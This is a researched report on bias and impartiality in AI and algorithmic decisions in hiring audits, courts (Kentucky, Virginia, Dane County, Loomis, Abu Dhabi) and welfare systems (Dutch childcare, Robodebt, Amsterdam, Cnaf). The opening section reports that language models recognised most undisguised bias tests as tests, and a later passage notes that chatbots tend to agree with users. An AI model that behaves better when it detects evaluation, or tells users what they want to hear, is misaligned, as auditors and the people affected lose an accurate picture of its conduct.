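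Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need attention first). They changed only the names and had the models rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White names and those of other groups showed a reliable difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

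The models recognised some of the tests as tests, which may partly explain why they behaved well. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one résumé under four names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked all four candidates equally, so the test was uninformative. The researchers disguised other tests by giving the candidates different qualifications. Only 2% of answers then described a fairness test, and there was still no sign of racial bias.

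The disguised tests were most precise for hiring. In lending and triage, they could have missed a bias as large as one that Lukk (2026) found when models allocated charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's materials and got results in the same directions, though too imprecise to confirm either effect. Lukk's test is the closest of these tests to a welfare decision, so good results in hiring should not reassure a benefits office.

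The lending and triage tests also have no human baseline, so they suggest that the models' bias is small, but not that it is smaller than a loan officer's or a nurse's. And a name is a weak signal of who someone is. Hofmann and colleagues, whom Vohra and Ravikiran cite, found that models responded more favorably to a group when a text named it than when the text only implied it, for example through dialect. Claimants' letters and asylum interviews contain many such cues.

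Finally, these audits test a model with a short instruction, but employers and agencies add their own data, filters and prompts. A good audit result for the underlying model would therefore not settle a case like the one against Workday, whose screening software is used by almost all of the largest American companies. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

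### Asking the same question again

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places out of four. This advantage was small, but at least as large as any effect of race or sex they measured in the rankings. A human recruiter might also favour whoever is listed first. With a model, an agency can easily correct for this by running the same list in several orders and averaging the results.

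Legal questions can produce much larger inconsistencies. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, cited by Posner and Saran, asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win in a set of legal disputes. Even with the randomness setting at zero, some models changed their answer in up to half of the disputes when asked exactly the same question again. GPT-5's 200 expected answers about the car accident show that newer models can be much more consistent, at least when the law is fairly clear.

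Some judges and legal scholars have proposed asking language models what the words of a law ordinarily mean, so that rulings depend less on the judge's own views. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise this as a false promise of objectivity. Waldon and colleagues, also cited by Posner and Saran, found that slight rewording often led to markedly different answers to legal questions. A judge can therefore influence the answer through the wording of the question, especially since chatbots tend to agree with their users. Unless the court keeps a record of every question, the losing side will see only the answer the judge chose to quote.

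## Courts: studies of risk scores in use and the first AI adjudicators

Courts that adopt a risk score nearly always leave the final decision to a judge, so the score can make decisions more impartial only if judges follow it and do so equally for everyone. Researchers have studied whether judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin do this.

These places had reasons besides curbing prejudice for adopting risk scores. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and Virginia wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, were concerned about possible racial disparities, among other things.

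### Kentucky: a recommendation judges could easily refuse

In Kentucky, a judge usually sets bail over the phone in a few minutes, after a court officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence. From March 2011 the officer could also mention a risk level from a new 12-question checklist. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the questions. For example, a pending case adds seven points and a past felony conviction adds one. A defendant who scores 14 or more out of 24 is rated high risk.

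In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because most other changes in Kentucky's courts that summer would have affected them too. Before the law, judges released about a third of defendants without money bail, although 90% were low or moderate risk. The law raised the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points. Officers calculated the risk levels the same way before and after, so better predictions can't explain the change. Some judges had probably ignored the levels until the law made them part of every call. After adjusting for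 this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the threshold.

Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature. The rate also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, which supports this explanation because judges already knew these people were safe. But judges would have behaved the same way if they were simply respecting the legislature's wishes or avoiding the effort of giving a reason. Ozer and colleagues also found that people don't blame a judge any less for following an algorithm's advice, so Kentucky's judges may have been counting on protection they didn't have.

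In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had fared about equally.

Most of the racial difference arose because judges responded differently to the law, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and in over half of the counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. Judges who saw many Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less often for everyone.

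An invented example shows how this can happen. In one county, 900 white and 100 Black defendants qualify for release, and the judge follows the recommendation 80% of the time. In another, 500 white and 500 Black defendants qualify, and the judge follows it 40% of the time. Neither judge considers race, yet across the two counties 66% of the white defendants go free without paying, compared with 47% of the Black defendants.

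It is less clear why the judges differed. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in racially mixed places, in which case race still mattered, but through voters. (Kentucky elects its judges.)

The study has other weaknesses. Courts did not assign the recommendation at random, and the data cover less than three months before the law took effect. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright had to leave those cases out. The 2025 version has no section on race, so the racial results come from the earlier draft.

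### Virginia: judges who spared the young

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores, but judges could ignore the scores in either case.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first tested whether judges paid attention to risk scores. They compared nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison with those who just missed the cutoff. The two groups were nearly identical in risk, but the first was 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and got sentences about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

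Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after Virginia's reform. Overall, the reform didn't change how many nonviolent offenders the state locked up. It shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced crime if the scores gave judges new information. They found no robust evidence that crime fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

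Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them high scores, but judges often treated them leniently. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old seems less culpable than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. A risk score estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend, but a sentence also depends on how much punishment the person deserves.

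It would therefore be wrong to call this leniency bias without further argument. A judge who is more lenient to all young defendants is giving weight to something that arguably belongs in the decision. This also affects the New York bail research described earlier, in which an algorithm appeared to do much better than judges. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such studies may count a judge's reluctance to jail teenagers as a mistake in prediction. (Their argument is weaker for New York, where the law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court.)

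Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where scores influenced judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

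The sex-offender score was meant to lengthen sentences and could only authorise longer ones, yet sentences fell on average. Several judges said in interviews that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low score may have made judges less afraid to be lenient, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

The published 2024 version of the 2019 working paper reaches the same main conclusion, that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

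### Dane County: a randomised trial

Dane County ran the most rigorous test of risk scores in court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official and the lawyers in a randomly selected half of its bail hearings saw the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation that a second formula produced from its scores. In the other half, they saw neither. The assessment uses age, criminal history and the current charge, but not race or sex.

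*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. The officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when officials saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants whose scores were shown to officials went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of those whose scores were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

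Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court didn't miss it much more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself rarely matters, since they estimate that the bail decision affected the later behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If that estimate is right, even a perfect score could not have made much difference to how people behaved.

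Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed early data and found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and harsher for men it rated as risky. If so, the score would widen an existing gap between the sexes even though its formula ignored sex.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. As mentioned earlier, the recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, and this was especially clear for non-white defendants. The researchers also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model, and it was too harsh as well. (It is an old model by now, and it saw only a dozen facts about each person.)

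The trial covered a single county. The same people made decisions with and without the score, so they may have learned from it and applied that in hearings without it. That would make the score's effect look smaller than it was.

### When judges follow a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky is a partial exception, perhaps because judges there received an explicit recommendation backed by the legislature.

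Even when average effects are modest, there can be large differences in whom judges choose to spare. The table compares what judges did with what would have happened if they had always followed the recommendations.

| | What judges did | If they had always followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: how much less likely Black defendants were than white ones to avoid money bail | 9.3 points | 3.3 points |
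| Virginia: increase in young defendants' chance of jail or prison, relative to older ones | 4 points | 15 points |
| Virginia: increase in young defendants' sentence length, relative to older ones | 12% | 53% |
| Dane County: share given cash bail in hearings with the score | 26% | 35% |

In Kentucky, judges' overrides made the racial gap much larger than following the recommendation would have. In Virginia, overrides protected young people from a formula that ignored culpability, and in Dane County they kept people from having to pay for their release. An agency therefore has to find out when officials depart from a score, and for whom, because it can't improve matters just by telling them to follow the score more or less often.

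Even full compliance by judges would not have made outcomes in Kentucky equal across races. Before the law, the overall racial gap was only about 1.4 points, because judges demanded money from most defendants of both races. Under full compliance, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Still, the great majority of both groups would have been better off.

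*Judging Risk*, a law review article, argues that the debate over biased risk scores has neglected how judges use them. It also gives a reason not to idealise judges' discretion: a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions there were arbitrary in practice.

### What State v. Loomis allows

Wisconsin also produced the best-known American ruling on risk scores. Eric Loomis was accused of involvement in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing, among other things, a high risk score from COMPAS, the tool whose unequal error rates ProPublica criticised.

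Loomis objected that the formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group and not an individual, and that COMPAS took sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It accepted the use of sex because this made the scores more accurate, and so chose accuracy over treating defendants the same regardless of sex.

The court let judges consider a score when deciding, for example, whether an offender could safely serve a sentence in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

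- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how the formula weighs each factor
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.

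A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review argued that these warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical. A judge learns from them that criticisms exist but not how serious they are, and a judge who can't see the formula can't work that out. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

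The limits are also hard to enforce. Deciding that someone can safely stay in the community is nearly the same as deciding not to imprison them. And a judge can always list other reasons for a sentence, even if the score was decisive, just as the federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy.

In the Dane County trial, judges went against about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, which suggests that they don't follow risk scores blindly.

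### Abu Dhabi's judicial platform

Reports of robot judges have been exaggerated before. In 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing one for small claims, but in 2022 the Estonian justice ministry said it had no such project.

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who heads the emirate's Judicial Department, announced Abu Dhabi's judicial AI platform in July 2026 as the first of its kind in the world, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Mansour bin Zayed* (2026). Its first phase began operating on 28 September. Al-Ittihad's *Abu Dhabi Judiciary Begins Operating the First Phase of the Judicial AI Platform* (2026) describes a "judicial assistant" that helps prosecutors and criminal judges analyse certain types of case, recommends decisions, and drafts judgments that cite laws and earlier rulings. The recommendations are not binding, and the human official makes the final decision.

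The press described this very differently. Le Matin's *Les Émirats lancent la première plateforme judiciaire d'intelligence artificielle au monde* (2026) said the platform would assist magistrates under human supervision. The summary of Titarenko's *Themis on Algorithms* said AI would start issuing judgments under supervision, though the article itself described a judge who edits and signs the machine's draft.

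The official case rested mainly on efficiency and simpler procedures. Titarenko also reports a promise of greater transparency. Titarenko's own argument is closer to impartiality, holding that the same facts should lead to the same result regardless of how well the judge slept. But Titarenko warns that a system trained on past rulings may inherit their prejudices, and that human control often becomes a formality as caseloads grow.

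That warning is plausible, given how the platform works. In Kentucky, a judge could override a recommendation with a couple of words, and the recommendation still had a large effect. A judge in Abu Dhabi who disagrees with a complete draft may have to write a new judgment, so agreeing is easier even for a judge who feels free to disagree. This may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it as one otherwise would.

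The department could test this by withholding the draft in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did with its score. If judges reach noticeably different verdicts without a draft, the recommendations are influencing them, even if the rules require them to decide independently.

Some of the department's other plans raise fewer concerns. Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) describes software that automatically lifts restrictions on debtors once they have paid. Lifting them takes almost no discretion, like issuing a birth certificate in Albania, and the debtor benefits from the speed.

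### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let a third party settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched what it called an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, assesses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

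The association promoted it mainly as faster and cheaper. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the association at the launch, has argued that many people and small businesses can't afford to resolve disputes at all, and that being heard matters as much to them as winning. The chance to correct the summary gives the parties some of what Leventhal called representation. This is an advantage over a busy human judge, who may never tell them how well their argument has come across.

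Good results in construction arbitration would be weak evidence about criminal trials. Two companies arguing about an unpaid invoice have both agreed to the procedure and can afford to lose, while a criminal defendant in Abu Dhabi has not chosen the platform.

### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Some of the strictest rules are in India, where the High Court of Kerala told the state's trial courts in July 2025 not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. The courts may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a person must check the results, and each court must keep a record of every use. Such a record would help a losing party find out what a judge had asked a chatbot.

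Indian judges had already experimented with AI. In 2023 Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT about the principles of bail for people accused of a cruel assault. He quoted the answer in a ruling that refused bail, but stated that the quotation was not an opinion on the merits of the case.

China's Supreme People's Court encourages courts to use AI widely, but its 2022 opinion on the subject says AI may not decide cases in place of a judge. The European Union's AI Act likewise states that AI can support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. In England and Wales, official guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

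In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a judge who had consulted ChatGPT in a dispute over medical fees for an autistic child. The court let the ruling stand because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the chatbot, and said that AI must not replace human reasoning.

All these rules depend on the difference between helping with a decision and making it. Kerala prohibits using AI to reach any finding, which makes violations easier to recognise. Abu Dhabi only requires a judge to sign the decision, so its platform can do nearly all the work of judging without breaking the rule.

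### Judges who disagree about AI judges

In his annual report for 2023, US Chief Justice John Roberts predicted that human judges would be around for a while. He argued that many legal decisions fall in grey areas that need human judgment, and that a judge at sentencing has to assess a defendant's sincerity, which a shaking hand or a change of voice can help reveal. He also noted that the public tends to consider human decisions fairer than "whatever the machine spits out", which is consistent with most experiments on fairness.

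Roberts's example is less persuasive than his general point, because people are bad at judging sincerity from behaviour. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 analysis of experiments on detecting lies found that people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A defendant's hand may shake because of guilt, fear or illness, and a judge who misreads it may be harsher to someone from an unfamiliar background. Judging sincerity from behaviour is one of the easiest ways for partiality to enter a decision.

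B. R. Gavai, who later became chief justice of India, asked in 2025 whether a machine without emotions or moral reasoning could grasp the complexities of a legal dispute. This is the old objection to Firth's ideal observer, applied to courts. The objection is strongest where the law calls for mercy or a judgment of character, and much weaker where the only issue is whether someone paid a bill.

Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, was more open to the idea. In 2023 he suggested that machines might eventually take some decisions, starting with very minor ones, as long as the parties knew which decisions a machine had made and could always appeal to a human judge. He doubted that people would ever accept a machine's decision on intensely personal matters, such as the welfare of children.

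## Welfare: what inquiries and audits found

A defendant usually has a lawyer who can dispute a risk score in front of the judge, but someone on benefits may not find out that software has assessed their case until a debt notice arrives. The most detailed evidence about these welfare systems comes from public inquiries, which can force officials to hand over documents, and from audits by outsiders who obtained the code or the results.

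Unlike experiments, inquiries can show how a system worked inside an agency. But governments usually set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, and nobody has counted the systems that work tolerably well, so we can't estimate from two national scandals how often welfare systems fail. Inquiries also rarely measure how many mistakes officials made before agencies adopted the software. Audits are selective too, though less so, because journalists tend to pick systems they already suspect.

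### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after news that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, politicians demanded stricter action against fraud. The authority began using a risk model that year to choose which applications to check.

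The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model flagged non-Dutch applicants as potential fraudsters more often than Dutch applicants. An official then reviewed the file by hand but got no explanation of the high score, so couldn't tell whether it reflected a suspicious invoice or the applicant's citizenship.

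A parent without Dutch citizenship had to be living in the country lawfully to qualify, so nationality had some relevance. But the authority could have checked lawful residence directly, without treating foreigners as more likely to cheat.

The model also adjusted itself as results came in, which Amnesty International says produced a discriminatory loop. Suppose, for example, that 10% of applications from non-Dutch parents and 10% from Dutch parents contain errors, and officials check 300 from the first group and 100 from the second. They find 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A program that counts errors without adjusting for the number of checks will rate non-Dutch parents as three times as risky, and officials will check even more of them.

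The worst harm came after families were flagged, because the authority read the law as all or nothing. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, with the state paying €10,000 and the parents owing €2,000. If the parents could document only €1,500 of their share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest court for such disputes accepted this reading until October 2019. Families fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, and in some cases broke up.

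The risk model was only one of the ways families were targeted. The authority also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents, including more than 200 families who had used the same childminding agency. Describing the affair simply as a case of a biased algorithm is therefore misleading. An unbiased model would have flagged families more fairly, but those it flagged would still have faced ruinous demands.

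The national ombudsman criticised the group investigations in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. The government resigned the next month, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million.

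Parents could see their own debt but could not see that the model favoured Dutch citizens. Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined data from several agencies to find likely fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 for violating the right to private life, before anyone had proved that it was biased. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the judges saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links based on income or an immigration background.

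### Robodebt, a fixed rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI. Simple arithmetic was enough to reveal the flaw in its central rule, and several government lawyers found it, but the scheme ran for about four years.

Ministers presented the scheme in 2015 as a way to recover overpaid benefits and save A$1.7 billion over five years. They promised savings and toughness on cheats more than fairness. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry, later heard evidence that there was very little welfare fraud. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which describes how the scheme worked.

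Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software compared that total with the income the person had declared. If the person did not explain a difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

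A person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half, earns A$26,000 that year. That is an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Each fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While on benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income declared to the benefits office | No claim | A$0 |
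| Apparently undeclared income | None | A$1,000 |

The person declared everything correctly but seems to have hidden A$13,000. The size of the debt depends on the benefit, but under a simplified rule where the first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, the apparent overpayment would be A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

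Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for people with casual or seasonal jobs. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The rule divided everyone's earnings the same way, so it was impartial by Gert's test, but its errors fell on people with the least secure work.

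### Who had to prove what

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch was only the start of an investigation. Each year, officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

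People often could not produce the old payslips they needed. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department sent letters to old addresses, and its staff left out the compliance division's phone number to make people respond online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

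Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. In February 2015, ministers read that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

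After newspapers reported many wrong debts in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The department misrepresented the history of its legal advice to the Ombudsman, who reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules followed the law. Ministers then used that report to answer critics. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion against averaging, but nobody asked for a final version.

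Two court cases ended the scheme in 2019, when the government's most senior legal adviser confirmed that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, well over the savings it had hoped for.

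The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and recommended no prosecutions because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Robodebt is poor evidence that belief in a machine's impartiality drives adoption, because the account given by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) points to the pursuit of savings and officials' eagerness to please ministers. Automation still mattered a great deal, because it removed the officer who might have phoned an employer, and it let the department repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and publish the rules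 for experts to examine. It also proposed a body with power to audit such systems. Those audits could document the systems that work, which inquiries can't do.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam developed its "Smart Check" model with the earlier Dutch scandals in mind. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding problems with a higher share of those it investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than its caseworkers. Here impartiality was an explicit part of the argument for adoption, and the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the model's advantages.

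Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its welfare-scoring model, for bias, took advice from a critic, and released the code when the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for it. Rotterdam and the French family benefits agency told the same journalists that they had never tested their models for bias. Smart Check is therefore the strongest test so far of what good-faith efforts can achieve in welfare scoring.

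Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about an application, none of which stated the applicant's sex or ethnicity, to predict whether the case deserved investigation. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Developers trained the model on past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. The city admitted that investigators' judgments of what deserved investigation were subjective.

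The table shows four ways of comparing how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These figures imply that investigators judged that roughly 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Chouldechova's formula implies that the city had to choose between measures because these rates differ. It chose the second measure because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

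The caseworkers were also biased, but in different directions. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants who had not deserved it. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion and removed most of the measured gap. But the gap between full-time parents and other people grew, and the city did not try to correct other biases.

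### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications. The model was biased again, mostly in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose while the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. The city announced in November that it was shelving the project.

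The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A correction that balances errors among last year's applicants may not balance them among this year's, and chance could easily have affected the results of a three-month pilot.

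There is a reasonable case that Amsterdam should have continued the pilot. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' account. It also calls the bias analysis inconclusive. If the city is right, stopping the pilot sent applicants back to a less accurate process that was also biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was proud of the system and saw it as a chance to remove bias, according to the article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

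The same article quotes a critic who saw "very fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using the model on real people. Braun, Geiger and Guo, in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, identify him as Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had advised the city informally for almost two years. The pilot can't establish that the problems were unfixable. But any harm from further attempts would have fallen on the applicants, and according to the journalists' figures, the promised reduction in investigations had not happened.

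The model replaced the caseworkers completely during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same kind of applicants. If the city had sent a random half of applications to caseworkers, as in the Dane County trial, it would have learned which was more biased that summer. The return of bias shows that the model was not impartial, but without that comparison it does not show that the caseworkers were less biased.

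### France's benefit score in 2026

The French family benefits agency, Cnaf, runs a risk score on a much larger scale. Its local offices pay 13.8 million households, which include nearly half the population. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the version in use since January. The score estimates how likely a household is to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. Inspectors see the score along with other information and decide whom to check.

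Cnaf says the new model should help pay people the right amount and limit discrimination. The model leaves out nationality, gender and address. It also leaves out previous checks and disputes, which should reduce the risk of a loop like the one the Dutch model created. For the first time, Cnaf has published the code and the weight of each factor, so outsiders can calculate how different households would score.

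Some of the remaining factors can still stand in for sex or disability. The model uses income, the amount of benefit received and whether a guardian manages the claim. A second version, for older periods, uses whether the household has declared maintenance payments, which are common after a separation. Cnaf argues that it can't avoid using economic circumstances, which is fair up to a point, since they determine what many people are owed.

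The model's target is also one-sided. Cnaf says that checks can reveal money owed to claimants, but it built the model to find overpayments. The model will therefore help underpaid households only if they happen to resemble overpaid ones.

Cnaf stresses that the score selects fewer than 1% of its checks. But most of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic exchanges of data. The score selected 6.5%, or about 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks that people notice, those in which an inspector examined documents or met the claimant.

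Inspecting only the people with the highest risk scores can widen the relative gap between groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove this for scarce benefits that an agency gives to the highest-ranked people first, and the same arithmetic applies to inspections. Suppose there are 1,000 lone parents and 1,000 other claimants, and the top risk category contains 100 lone parents and 20 others. An agency that inspects only this category is five times as likely to inspect a lone parent as another claimant. If it also inspects the next category, with 400 lone parents and 380 others, the ratio falls to 1.25, but the number of people inspected rises from 120 to 900.

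Lone parents are central to the legal challenge. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul a decision by Cnaf's director. Their brief, published by the social workers' association ANAS, argues that targeting single-parent families amounts to direct sex discrimination, and it also relies on data protection law. ENAR's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reports that ten more organisations joined in January 2026 and that the claimants then expected a hearing that spring. The court had not ruled as of early 2026.

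Cnaf has since replaced the model, which complicates the case. La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading the claimants, points out that Cnaf was still using the 2018 version when its director made the disputed decision. The group has asked for that version's code. A ruling against the old model might therefore not settle the argument about the new one. Meanwhile, France's employment service has used 7,000 files to test a tool that chooses whom to check, and could extend it to more than six million people, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026).

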